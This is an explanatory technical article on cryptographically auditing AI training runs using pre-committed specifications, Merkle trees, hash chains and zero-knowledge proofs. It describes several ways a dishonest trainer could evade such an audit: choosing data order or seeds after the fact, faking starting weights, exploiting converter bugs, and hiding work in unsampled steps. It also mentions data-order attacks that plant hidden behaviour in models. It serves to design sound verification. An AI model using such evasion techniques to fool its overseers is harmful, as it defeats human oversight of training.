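# Auditing an AI training run with a specification committed in advance and Merkle commitments to the computation

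## Training runs, hashes and commitments: the background

In an audit of an AI training run, someone other than the developer checks that the developer trained a model the way it claims. The training run is a long computation, often spread over thousands of chips for weeks or months, that turns random numbers into a working model. One proposed kind of audit uses cryptographic commitments. Before the run, the developer publishes short digests of its procedure, its data and the model's starting numbers. During the run, it publishes digests of the computation. An auditor later picks parts of the run at random and checks that each follows from what the developer published.

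### Why regulators and buyers rely on the developer's word

Regulators and customers currently learn how a developer trained a model by asking the developer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes such claims as resting on trust and reputation. That trust weakens as more developers enter the market, and rival governments may not extend it to each other at all. Some laws impose duties based on how much computing a training run uses, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that enforcing them also depends on self-reporting. What regulators and customers lack is verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. The report includes the properties of a training run among the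 claims that verification should cover.

A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a large one has hundreds of billions of them. Nobody can tell from the weights exactly which documents the developer trained the model on, how many chips it used, or whether it secretly trained on the questions of a test on which it later reported a high score. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, pointed out that releasing an open model's code and data along with its weights still does not show that the weights came from that code and data. In their view, competitive pressure and the experimental nature of the work also tempt developers who mean no harm to understate how much training a model took and how many unplanned changes it needed.

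Training a model again and comparing the results is not a reliable way to check the original run. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck* that two honest runs with different random starting weights end in different, equally valid models. Small differences in how chips round numbers make even otherwise identical runs diverge. Choi and colleagues also observed that a government repeating every run would spend as much on computing as all the developers together. It is more practical to repeat short stretches of a run. Given a saved state and the data that came next, an auditor can repeat a few steps with a modest amount of computing and arrive at the recorded result, or very near it.

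### A single training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights arranged in layers. Its architecture is the number of layers, their widths, and the operation each one performs. Training changes the weights a little at a time, and each change is called a step.

In each step the trainer's software draws a batch, a small group of examples from the training data. The forward pass runs the batch through the layers and produces predictions. A loss function turns the gap between the predictions and the right answers into one number. Next comes the backward pass, which works out the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimiser, which is a rule for updating weights, uses the gradient to move each weight in the direction that should lower the loss. The next step starts from these new weights. For the simplest optimiser,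 stochastic gradient descent, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, give a formula that amounts to this:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · gᵢ₋₁

Here Wᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights before step i, gᵢ₋₁ for the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move.

Consider one training step for a model with a single weight, w = 2, that predicts w times x. The batch holds two examples, x = 1 with the correct answer 3 and x = 2 with the correct answer 5. The forward pass gives 2 and 4. Each prediction is 1 too low, so the loss, which is the average squared error, is 1. The gradient is the average of 2 × (prediction − answer) × x, which is (−2 − 4) / 2 = −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 2.3, and the loss on the same batch falls to 0.325. An auditor who knows the old weight, the batch, the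 loss function and the learning rate can repeat this calculation, so if the trainer recorded a new weight of 2.4, the auditor can tell that something in the trainer's account is false.

Real runs repeat the same operation on a larger scale. One of the modest models that Choi and colleagues trained for their experiments had 124 million weights and took 18,000 steps, each on a batch of 491,520 tokens (words or pieces of words). To repeat any one step of such a run, an auditor needs:

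- the weights before the step, and the optimiser's own state, since common optimisers keep running averages of earlier gradients
- the exact batch, including any random alteration the software made to the examples
- the architecture and the loss function
- the hyperparameters, meaning settings the trainer chooses, such as the learning rate in force at that step
- the training seed, a number from which the software derives its random choices
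- the software, the type of chip and the numerical precision, because these affect rounding

A training step also produces intermediate tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as a layer's output or a gradient. Developers normally discard them, but an auditor who has them can check a step piece by piece without waiting for the final weights.

### Hash functions and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a snapshot of a model with 405 billion weights, which Peigné and colleagues put at 810 gigabytes. A tiny change in the input produces a very different output. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist because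 there are more possible inputs than outputs, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256.

A commitment is a short published value that ties its author to some data. It is binding if the author cannot later produce different data that fit the value, and hiding if the value reveals nothing about the data to anyone else. A plain hash is binding because cheating would require a collision, meaning different data with the same hash, but it is not always hiding. For example, learning rates tend to come from a short list of customary values, so if a trainer publishes the hash of its learning rate, an outsider can hash every candidate and see which one matches. An outsider can identify a well-known public dataset from its hash in the same way. The usual solution is to hash the data together with a long random number that the trainer keeps secret until it opens the commitment, so that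 an outsider would have to guess the random number as well.

A trainer can commit to a false description of its training run, so a commitment does not show that the description is true. The commitment does prevent the trainer from changing the description once an auditor starts asking questions.

### A Merkle tree with eight leaves

If the trainer committed to a whole run with a single hash, an auditor who wanted to check one piece would need everything else that went into the hash. A Merkle tree avoids this. The trainer hashes each piece separately, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. This last hash, the Merkle root, commits the trainer to every piece.

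This example uses eight pieces of data, each reduced to a two-digit number so the arithmetic can be done by hand. The toy hash of a single piece a is the last two digits of 3a + 1, and the toy hash of a pair of hashes a and b is the last two digits of 3a + 7b + 1.

| Level | Values, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Pieces of data (leaves) | 11, 45, 27, 30, 19, 21, 72, 50 |
| Hash of each piece | 34, 36, 82, 91, 58, 64, 17, 51 |
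| Hash of each pair | 55, 84, 23, 09 |
| Hash of each group of four | 54, 33 |
| Root | 94 |

The third piece, 27, hashes to 3 × 27 + 1 = 82. Combining that hash with its neighbour, 91, gives 3 × 82 + 7 × 91 + 1 = 884, and the last two digits, 84, go in the row below. The trainer publishes only the root, 94.

Now the auditor asks for the third piece. The trainer opens it by handing over 27 and three sibling hashes, 91, 55 and 33, one for each level. The auditor hashes 27 and gets 82. Then 82 with 91 gives 84, 55 with 84 gives 54, and 54 with 33 gives 94, which matches the published root. The position of the piece determines whether each sibling goes on the left or the right, so the opening also confirms that 27 came third. The trainer doesn't reveal the other seven pieces. The auditor does learn the hash of the fourth piece, so a trainer who needs secrecy mixes a random number into every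 leaf.

If the trainer answers 28 instead of 27, the auditor computes 85, 93, 17 and finally 83, which is not the root, so the trainer fails the check. With the toy hash, the trainer can make the false answer pass by also changing a sibling. If it gives 04 in place of 91, then 3 × 85 + 7 × 4 + 1 = 284, which ends in 84. The true pair (82, 91) also hashes to 84, so the pairs collide and every hash above them is correct. With SHA-256, the same fraud would require a collision somewhere on the path from leaf to root, which nobody knows how to find.

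Openings stay small as trees grow, because doubling the number of entries adds only one sibling hash. A tree over 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion, has 30 levels above its leaves. Opening one entry takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, plus the entry itself. Peigné and colleagues plan for trees of this depth. Most of the work is in building the tree, since the trainer must hash every entry and then almost as many pairs of hashes.

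### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

An ordinary opening shows the auditor the piece of data. A trainer that wants to keep even that piece secret can offer a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the example above, the statement might be that the trainer knows a third piece which leads to the published root and is smaller than 50. The auditor runs a program that checks the proof and becomes convinced that the statement is true, without learning that the number is 27. An honest trainer can always produce a proof that passes, while a trainer whose statement is false has only a negligible chance of doing so. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, caution that people often say "zero-knowledge" when they mean "succinct" (compact). A succinct proof is not always zero-knowledge,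 so a trainer that wants to keep its architecture secret should check whether the proof it uses is.

### The trainer, the auditor and the order of the audit

The trainer carries out the training run and must respond to the audit, and the auditor checks the run. Cryptographers call them the prover and the verifier. The auditor may be a regulator overseeing a company in its own country, or an international body overseeing a state. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats the trainer as a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. Designs differ in how much they let the auditor see. Choi and colleagues assume the trainer can trust the auditor with its data and weights, whereas Peigné and colleagues want the auditor to see little beyond hashes, proofs and publicly declared limits.

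The audit proceeds in five moves:

1. Commit. Before the run, the trainer publishes a commitment to its data, its starting weights and its training specification, a machine-readable description of one complete training step.
2. Record. During the run, the trainer publishes Merkle roots over its checkpoints (saved states from which the run could resume), over intermediate tensors, or over both.
3. Freeze. The list of published roots closes, and from then on nobody can change, add or remove an entry. In the design of Peigné and colleagues the auditor signs a final entry to close it.
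4. Sample. Only now does anyone reveal the audit seed, a random value that decides which parts of the run the auditor will check. It has nothing to do with the training seed.
5. Check. The trainer opens the chosen parts against the frozen record. The auditor runs them again, or verifies a zero-knowledge proof that they are correct.

Much of the security comes from having the trainer commit to its record before the sample is drawn. A trainer that knew the sample in advance could compute those parts honestly and invent the rest, and one that could still edit its record after the draw could repair whatever the auditor was about to check. Quite different systems therefore follow this order. In *OVIG* (2026), where a provider trains a model on a publicly specified task, the Merkle commitment stops the provider from altering saved states once it has seen which intervals the auditors drew. Nguyen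 and colleagues suggest taking the random draw from a blockchain's next block, which does not exist until after the trainer has committed. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* goes further by entirely separating the capture of evidence from its evaluation, with random sampling from records committed beforehand.

### From Proof-of-Learning to the 2026 designs

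Current designs keep the basic structure of an older scheme, Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle disputes over who owned a model. The trainer logged its weights at intervals, together with the indices and hashes of the data used in between. To save effort, a verifier re-ran only the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. The scheme was meant to ensure that faking a log took at least as much computation as honest training. Nguyen and colleagues recount that later researchers built fake logs that passed the check with less computation.

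Shavit applied the idea to government oversight in 2023. This changed the opponent, because a state hiding a forbidden run may be willing to spend more on faking its record than the run itself cost. Shavit defined the training transcript (hyperparameters, data in order, intermediate weights) and suggested that trainers commit to the hyperparameters and data at the start. In the same year, Choi and colleagues developed tests of whether a transcript names the data the trainer used. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the auditor repeats the training, copies the trainer's rounding from a log and builds its own Merkle root.

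In June 2026, Peigné and colleagues proposed a design that combines these methods: a specification committed in advance, Merkle roots of the computation at every step, independent observation of the traffic between machines, and zero-knowledge proofs in place of disclosure. Most of their cost figures are estimates, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

The systems that researchers have run are simpler and work on smaller models. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) keep a signed chain of records covering every update and replay a random selection of the updates. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The models in SciCheck had between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. Peigné and colleagues calculate their costs for a model with 405 billion weights, about 200 times the size of the largest of these.

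## Committing to the procedure and data before the run

Before training starts, the trainer in the design of Peigné and colleagues publishes a single hash:

h_commit = H( H(arch_spec) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(w₀) )

H is a hash function, ‖ joins values end to end, arch_spec is the training specification, and w₀ is the starting weights. The trainer keeps the specification private and gives the auditor only its hash. The trainer commits to the dataset and the starting weights with Merkle roots because it will later need to open individual examples and weights.

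The hash of the specification fixes the calculation. The dataset root fixes which examples the trainer may use and the position of each one. The root of w₀ fixes every starting weight and the shape of the model. If the trainer declared layers 16,384 numbers wide and used wider ones, its weights would sit at different positions in the tree, and an opening at a position the auditor chooses would fail. A trainer can add a fourth hash that covers limits it promises to respect, such as a cap on total computation.

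Everyone must join the parts in the same order, but Peigné and colleagues put the dataset before the starting weights in some passages and after them in others. An implementation would have to choose one order.

Liu and Sharma's system commits the trainer to less in advance. Its opening record holds hashes of the starting weights, the optimiser's starting state and the function that performs a step, but the trainer hashes each batch of data only when the run reaches it. An auditor can therefore learn which data the trainer used, but not whether the trainer had planned to use them. In *OVIG*, the customer publishes the starting model, the data and the procedure.

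### What the specification contains

Peigné and colleagues give a schema for the specification, which groups its contents roughly as follows.

| Part | What the trainer declares |
|---|---|
| Layers | Every operation in each layer, forward and backward, with its dimensions |
| Optimiser | The rule that updates the weights, such as stochastic gradient descent or Adam |
| Precision | Number formats, rounding rule, order of addition, type of chip, versions of key routines |
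| Communication | The messages between chips, and the order in which chips add up the numbers they exchange |
| Parallelism | How the trainer divides the model and the batch among chips |
| Data loading | The batch size and the way the software draws each batch from the committed dataset |
| Random numbers | The seeds for shuffling the data and for other random choices |
| Recording points | The tensors whose Merkle roots the trainer publishes during the run |

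The trainer describes each layer using a fixed set of operations: matrix multiplication, attention (which lets each token draw on the tokens around it), activation functions, two kinds of normalisation, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For Llama 3.1, the 405-billion-weight model used for the cost estimates, the list would cover 126 layers. The trainer also has to list the operations of the backward pass separately. Each forward multiplication C = A · B requires two more, one for the gradient of A and one for the gradient of B. The auditor's checking program rejects any operation outside the set, so a trainer that invents a new kind of layer cannot use the method until someone extends the program.

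The order of addition matters because chips round after every sum. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time, so the order can still change the result. The specification therefore sets one order for the sums inside a chip and another for the sums that combine results from several chips. It doesn't need to set an order of addition for messages that only move data.

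The trainer declares one master seed for the data and the random choices. The software derives separate random values from it for each step and purpose, using the step number and a label. Anyone who has the specification and the dataset can therefore work out the batch for step 50,000 before the run begins. Some settings respond to events during training. Dynamic loss scaling, for instance, adjusts a multiplier that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero. For these settings, the trainer declares the adjustment rule instead of the values. According to the paper, the guarantees do not cover any source of randomness or ordering convention that the trainer leaves out.

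It is less clear where the learning rate is committed. The schema has an entry for the optimiser but does not list its settings. The formal definition of a valid run lists the number of steps and the training schedule as public settings, but the formula for h_commit has no separate term for them. An implementation would have to put the schedule inside the specification or publish it alongside the hash, since otherwise the trainer could choose its learning rates during the run.

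### What a trainer could choose later

In the one-weight model from the previous section, the same data and rule can produce different final weights if the order of the data changes. The model starts at w = 2 with a learning rate of 0.1, and this time the trainer uses its two examples one after the other. If x = 1 comes first, the weight moves to 2.2 and then to 2.44. If x = 2 comes first, it moves to 2.4 and then to 2.52. Ten examples can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a trainer that had not committed to an order could search these for one that fitted the result it wanted to defend.

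A trainer who controls the order of the training data can also use it to steer the model. In published experiments, mostly on small image classifiers, attackers who changed only this order slowed the models' learning, undid earlier progress or planted hidden behaviour. Committing to a shuffling seed in advance makes such an attack harder, because the trainer can no longer choose the next batch after seeing how the model responded to the last one. The trainer could still test many seeds on a smaller model and then commit to the most useful one. The auditor could prevent this by supplying part of the seed after the trainer has committed to the data, but Peigné and colleagues do not include such a step.

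Leaving other random seeds unspecified would create the same problem. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random part of the network at each step. The seed determines which part, so a result that is wrong under one seed may be right under another. A trainer that named its seed only during the audit could search for one that made a discrepancy disappear.

With the starting weights left open, a trainer could work backwards from the result. For the batch that contains both examples, the update in the one-weight model simplifies to:

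new weight = 0.5 × old weight + 1.3

Starting from 2 gives 2.3, as before. A trainer that wanted to end at 7 could claim to have started at 11.4, and an auditor who repeated the step would get exactly 7. Working backwards through a large network is far harder, but the trainer could more easily take a model it has already trained on undeclared data and present it as the starting point. If it then trains honestly from there, every step in the record will be correct.

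Committing to w₀ before the run prevents the trainer from working backwards, but not from starting with a trained model. The hash shows that the trainer had chosen those weights by a certain date, not where they came from. Peigné and colleagues leave checking how the trainer generated the weights to a later upgrade, which would need a public register of rules for generating starting weights and exact definitions of how each rule draws, rounds and stores its numbers. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the origin of the starting weights because they want to support fine-tuning, which begins from a trained model. They rely on the verifier having the starting weights and being able to inspect them, whereas an auditor in the design of Peigné and colleagues never sees the weights.

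### The genesis proof

To tie the published hash to a real computation, Peigné and colleagues require a genesis proof, which the trainer produces once at the start:

1. The trainer publishes h_commit.
2. The auditor picks random positions in the dataset and sends them to the trainer.
3. The trainer puts together a batch from the examples at those positions, in the order that the committed procedure prescribes.
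4. Starting from w₀, the trainer runs one full step on this batch: forward pass, backward pass and optimiser update. The result is a new set of weights, w₁.
5. The trainer produces a zero-knowledge proof that each example sits at its claimed position under the dataset root, that the step followed the specification, and that the step led to w₁.

Suppose the dataset for the one-weight model has four examples: x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with correct answers 3, 5, 7 and 9. The auditor picks positions 1 and 3. The model predicts 2 and 6, each 1 too low, so the gradient is (−2 − 6) / 2 = −4 and the new weight is 2.4. Now suppose the trainer's software also applies weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, but the specification does not mention it. The software might then produce 2.38, and the trainer could not prove that this number follows from the specification.

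The trainer cannot prepare a clean step in advance because the auditor chooses the batch after the commitment. The random choice also tests whether the trainer holds the data. If the trainer could not open 5% of the positions in the dataset, a batch of 128 random examples would have about a 0.14% chance of missing them all. If it could not open 1%, the chance would be about 28%, so small gaps can go unnoticed. The proof also does not show what the examples contain, so a dataset of meaningless text would pass.

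Peigné and colleagues estimate that, for a model the size of Llama 3.1, a genesis proof on a normal batch would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. A smaller batch would cut the cost to about $1,000. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a large language model in the number formats that training uses.

The proof establishes only that the specification matches a real calculation at step 0. A trainer with undeclared weight decay could switch it off for the genesis step and back on afterwards, so only checks on later steps can show that the trainer kept to the specification. The trainer could also run the genesis step on separate machines, which is one reason the design includes a network tap. The paper notes that the proof is no evidence of how well the model learns or how much computing the whole run uses.

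The design is also unclear about what happens to w₁. In the main description, these weights become the first link in the public record, so the run would continue from them. In the formal definition, the first step of the run starts from w₀ again and uses the batch determined by the trainer's seed, which makes the genesis step a separate test. Either version could work, but an honest run will fail its first check unless the trainer and the auditor agree on which one to use.

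### When a run departs from the plan

Peigné and colleagues assume that one specification covers the whole run. Real runs change, and Aguirre and Millet suspected that developers understate how often. For example, developers often train on longer passages of text late in pre-training, but the schema gives each attention operation a single sequence length. Planned changes like this are easier to handle than unplanned ones. A trainer could commit to two specifications and name the step at which the second takes over, although the schema has no field for this.

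**Restarts.** When a machine fails, the trainer reloads a checkpoint and continues. If the checkpoint is complete, including the position in the data and the state of every random process, and the computation repeats exactly, the run will pass through the same states as before, so the specification does not need to change. If the trainer resumes with fewer chips or a different type of chip, the specification needs to be updated, because it declares how work is divided among the chips and the order in which their results are summed.

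Even an exact restart could look suspicious. In the design of Peigné and colleagues, the auditor compares the number of steps in the trainer's record with the number observed by the network tap, and extra steps on the tap suggest hidden training. If a trainer loses 200 steps to a crash and repeats them, the tap will observe 200 more steps than the record contains. The record would need a way to mark steps as abandoned and repeated, which Peigné and colleagues do not describe. The same problem would arise if the trainer returned to an earlier checkpoint after noticing that a faulty chip had corrupted the weights.

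Liu and Sharma are stricter and treat an aborted run as a rejected one. As soon as the trainer commits to the result of an update, their software decides whether to check it. If the trainer could abort and start again, it could keep trying until the software happened to skip its false updates. In the design of Peigné and colleagues, the auditor reveals the sample only after the record has closed, so restarting before then gives the trainer no such advantage. This design can therefore tolerate honest restarts more easily.

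**Altered learning rates.** An engineer who sees the loss rising may lower the learning rate by hand. If the trainer committed to a fixed schedule, every later step then departs from the commitment, and the trainer fails the audit even if it is honest. Liu and Sharma's system would also reject the change, because it counts the learning-rate schedule as part of the optimiser's state and requires the state at the end of one update to match the state at the start of the next. If the trainer can foresee the problem, it can commit to a rule, such as halving the learning rate whenever the loss has not fallen for 1,000 steps. Peigné and colleagues already handle dynamic loss scaling this way. However, a rule set in advance cannot cover decisions that an engineer makes by judgement during the run.

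A trainer may discover halfway through a run that part of its dataset is corrupt, or may obtain better data. The dataset root does not cover the new examples, so the trainer cannot open them when the auditor samples a step that used them. Leaving out bad examples also causes trouble because it shifts the batches that the seed dictates. In Liu and Sharma's system, the trainer can change its data freely because it commits to each batch only on reaching it, but this means the auditor cannot hold the trainer to an original plan.

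**Amendments.** A trainer could in principle commit to each change before it takes effect. Neither Peigné and colleagues nor Liu and Sharma give a procedure for this, so the following is a sketch of what one would need.

The trainer would add an entry to its record containing the hash of the new specification, the root of the new dataset and the number of the first step that uses them. In effect, this would end one run and start another from the same weights. The entry would also have to cover the optimiser's state. The original h_commit can omit it because most optimisers start with empty averages, but partway through a run those averages affect every update. The auditor could then ask for a new genesis proof, which at the estimated prices would add little to the cost of a large run.

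The auditor would also have to sample each stretch between amendments separately. If it checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps at random, a stretch of 50 steps has about a 60% chance of not being checked at all. A trainer could use such a stretch for something it wanted to hide and then change the specification back.

Frequent amendments would also weaken the original commitment. Each one lets the trainer choose the data, its order and the seeds after seeing how the model has developed. An auditor could limit this by requiring the trainer to keep the original seed and give a reason for each change. The record would show when the trainer made each change, but someone would still have to judge whether the reason was good.

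### Mixture-of-experts models

Peigné and colleagues designed their method for dense models, which use every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. Kimi K2 routes each token to eight experts per layer, so it uses only about 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights for each token.

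For a dense model, the specification determines every operation before the run. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of expert depends on the token and on weights that are still changing. Nobody can list the choices for step 40,000 in advance. The trainer can, however, commit to the rule for choosing experts before the run and record the choices as they occur. The proposed extension has five parts:

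- At each step, the trainer publishes a Merkle root over the experts chosen for every token. Without it, the trainer could assign a token to a different expert when the auditor asked.
- The proof shows that the chosen experts had the highest scores, either through a dedicated circuit or by comparing scores in pairs.
- The specification includes a rule for ties, such as choosing the expert with the lower number. The 16-bit format that many trainers use keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so two experts can receive the same score.
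- The specification lists any extra terms in the loss function that encourage the router to spread tokens evenly.
- The trainer and the auditor agree on a format for the messages that carry tokens to experts on other chips. The layout of these messages now depends on the routing, which makes them harder to match with the trainer's record.

The work needed for a proof grows with the number of weights used per token, not the total number. A proof for Kimi K2 should therefore take much less work than one for a dense model with a trillion weights, but more than one for a dense model with 32 billion, because the checker has to verify all eight experts behind each sampled value. No figures are given, since they depend on sampling choices that have not yet been made.

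### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and the trainer updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The answers, called rollouts, are the training data. They do not exist before the run, so a dataset root published at the start can cover at most the prompts.

Peigné and colleagues again propose to commit to the process that produces the data. A language model chooses each word at random according to probabilities it computes, and the seed determines those random choices, so the same weights, prompt and seed should always give the same answer. The specification would include the seeds and the sampling settings. The trainer would then prove that the committed model and seeds produce the stored rollouts. This requires the software that generates text, as well as the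 software that trains the model, to reproduce its results exactly. If a rounding difference changes one word, everything after that word may change too.

The specification must also define the reward. If the reward follows a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, the specification can contain the rule. If another model assigns the reward, that model needs an h_commit for its own training run, and the specification refers to that h_commit. Many methods also penalise the model for drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy, which the specification would identify through the record of the pre-training run. Some algorithms, such as PPO, ignore part of the gradient when the probability of a word has changed too much, and the proof would have to check this condition for each sampled word.

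The recommended starting point is mathematics and programming tasks with rule-based rewards, because these need no reward model. The extension does not cover a model that learns by using live websites or other outside services. The trainer cannot reproduce a web page that has since changed, so it would have to record each response as it arrived, and the auditor would need other evidence that the record was genuine.

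A dataset root binds the trainer to particular examples, and the auditor can in principle establish before the run that a certain document is not among them. With these extensions, seeds and reward rules bind the trainer only to a way of generating examples, and nobody knows what those examples will contain until the model has written them.

Peigné and colleagues describe both extensions as additions to the design, not a redesign, but neither exists yet. They chose dense pre-training as their first target because it is the simplest case and because, by their account, pre-training still uses the largest single block of computing. They do not estimate how much frontier training this leaves out. The share is certainly large, though companies that keep their architectures secret make an exact figure impossible. Of the three very large models they name as examples, only Llama 3.1 is dense. DeepSeek-V3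 and Kimi K2 are mixtures of experts, so the basic design cannot cover even their pre-training. Developers now also put practically all leading models through some form of reinforcement learning, which the basic design does not cover either.

### Converting training code into a specification

Developers write training code in frameworks such as PyTorch or JAX, so a converter has to translate it into the vocabulary of the specification. The converter would trace the operations in the forward and backward passes, match each one to an entry in the vocabulary, add the optimiser and the communication between chips, and write the result in a standard form. It should produce the same specification from any two programs that do the same thing, and it should stop with an error, rather than skip ahead, when an operation is not in the vocabulary. Peigné and colleagues list this converter among their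 open problems. An earlier tool, ZKML, converts models for proofs about their use, but not about their training.

Liu and Sharma avoid translation by using the self-contained compiled program that PyTorch and JAX can already export for a training step. Their system signs this program and reruns it to check an update. The user only has to indicate which inputs are weights, optimiser state and data. The system also measures the program's size, because a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared training data inside it. This approach already works, but it relies on rerunning the step, whereas a zero-knowledge checker like the one Peigné and colleagues propose needs each operation in a form it supports.

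Peigné and colleagues argue that bugs in the converter would hurt honest trainers but not help dishonest ones. The auditor compares the run with the committed specification and never looks at the original code. If the converter writes the wrong activation function into the specification, an honest trainer's recorded tensors will not match it, and its proofs will fail. A dishonest trainer gains nothing from this bug, because it could already write any specification by hand and would still have to prove that its run matched.

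This is right as long as nobody relies on the code itself. But a regulator might read and approve a trainer's PyTorch code and trust the converter to translate it. If the code excludes certain examples from the loss but a bug in the converter drops this exclusion, a trainer that knows about the bug could run the version without the exclusion and truthfully prove that it followed the specification. The regulator would wrongly believe that the trainer had run the approved code. To prevent this, the regulator would have to examine the specification, which the trainer wants to keep private, or test the converter as carefully as the checking program.

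The argument also does not extend to the checking program. If its developers reused part of the converter and the same error got into both, the checker could accept a calculation that the specification does not describe. A converter known to be unreliable would also help cheats, since a trainer that failed an audit could blame the software. The auditor would then have to investigate each failure or excuse some of them.

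The genesis proof would catch many converter bugs before an honest trainer had spent much on the run. It would miss errors in anything inactive at step 0, such as a later change in the learning rate or a rule that applies only when gradients become unusually large. An honest trainer might discover such an error only when an auditor sampled a step from the middle of a finished run.

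## Recording the run in hash trees

During training, the trainer must record evidence of what it computes. It can hash the weights at intervals, hash them at every step, or also hash the intermediate tensors inside each step. A finer record lets an auditor trace a fault to a smaller part of the run, but it requires more hashing. The trainer must also be able to produce the original data for every hash, which for a large model is harder than the hashing itself.

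### Checkpoints, steps and tensors

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the trainer records only checkpoints, hashing the weights with SHA-256 at regular intervals and putting the hashes into a Merkle tree. The auditor repeats the whole run and builds its own tree. If the roots match, the audit ends. Otherwise, the two parties compare the hashes one level down, move into the earlier half that differs, and repeat until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten rounds. A judge can then settle the dispute by rerunning only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one.

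The tree takes up only kilobytes because each checkpoint adds a 32-byte hash. But the interval between checkpoints limits how precisely the auditor can locate a fault. The table shows this for a run of 100,000 steps on a model with 126 layers.

| What the trainer hashes | Number of hashes | Where the auditor can place a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weights every 1,000 steps | 100 | A stretch of 1,000 steps |
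| Weights at every step | 100,000 | One step |
| Six tensors per layer at every step | 75.6 million | Part of one layer in one step |

Hashing the weights at every step lets an auditor trace a fault to one update, but for a large model even one update is a huge calculation spread over many chips. If the trainer also hashes the tensors computed within each step, the auditor can check a much smaller piece, such as a single number in one layer's output.

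### Six tensors per layer

In the design of Peigné and colleagues, the trainer hashes six tensors in every layer at every step: the layer's input, the queries, keys and values (Q, K and V), the attention output, and the layer's output. In attention, the model compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens and uses the resulting scores to blend their values. The six tensors therefore divide a layer into three parts that an auditor can check separately:

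- from the layer's input to Q, K and V
- from Q, K and V to the attention output
- from the attention output to the layer's output

The trainer cannot hash the attention scores because fast attention software works through them in small blocks and never writes the full array to the GPU's main memory. Two large tensors in the last part of the layer do reach memory, but to save time, the trainer hashes them only if the auditor picks that layer. Hashing them then adds about a second per layer to the response.

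This delay creates a problem that the paper does not address. In its formal protocol, one seed determines the steps, layers and individual numbers that the auditor will check. When the trainer hashes the two delayed tensors, it already knows which of their numbers will be checked, so it could calculate those correctly and invent the rest. To prevent this, the auditor would have to choose which positions to check in these tensors after receiving their roots.

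All six tensors on the list come from the forward pass. To check the backward pass and the update, an auditor also needs roots for the gradients, weights and optimiser state. The list omits these, although other parts of the paper assume that the trainer publishes them.

### Linking the steps in a chain

At the end of step t, the trainer combines its hashes for the step into one root, Com(wₜ). It then adds a link to a chain:

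anchor₀ = H( "ANCHOR/INIT" ‖ h_commit )

anchorₜ = H( "ANCHOR/LINK" ‖ anchorₜ₋₁ ‖ Com(wₜ) ‖ hₜ ‖ t )

Here hₜ is a tag that the network tap computes from the traffic it observed during the step. The labels in quotation marks prevent anyone from passing off a hash made for one purpose as one made for another. Starting from h_commit ties the chain to one published plan, and including t fixes each entry's position. After the final step, T, the auditor signs h_commit, T and the last link together.

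Each link depends on the one before it, so an edit changes every later link. The toy hash from the Merkle tree example, which keeps the last two digits of 3a + 7b + 1, can show this. Here a is the previous link and b is the current step's record. Suppose the chain starts at 94 and the trainer later changes the record of step 2 from 58 to 59.

| Step | Record | Original link | Link after the edit |
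|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 94 | 94 |
| 1 | 12 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 58, later 59 | 08 | 15 |
| 3 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| 4 | 71 | 66 | 29 |

The auditor signed 66, but the edited chain ends in 29. With a real hash function, hiding the edit would require finding a collision, as it would in a Merkle tree.

Without the signature, a trainer could recompute all the links after an edit and present the new chain as the original. An auditor who receives each link as the trainer produces it would notice such a change even before the chain is signed. The published record is also small, taking 6.4 MB for 100,000 steps if Com(wₜ) and hₜ take 32 bytes each.

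The chain preserves only the hashes, and the auditor's signature does not show whether the trainer has kept the weights and tensors behind them. If the trainer cannot open an entry that the auditor picks, the audit fails under this design, which does not allow a second draw.

### What the hashing costs

Peigné and colleagues calculate the amount of data to hash for a 2,048-token slice of the batch in Llama 3.1. The layer input has 16,384 numbers per token, or 67 MB in total at two bytes each. Q, the attention output and the layer output are the same size. K and V take only 4 MB each, because the model computes 128 sets of queries but only 8 sets of keys and values. One layer therefore produces about 275 MB, and 126 layers produce about 35 GB.

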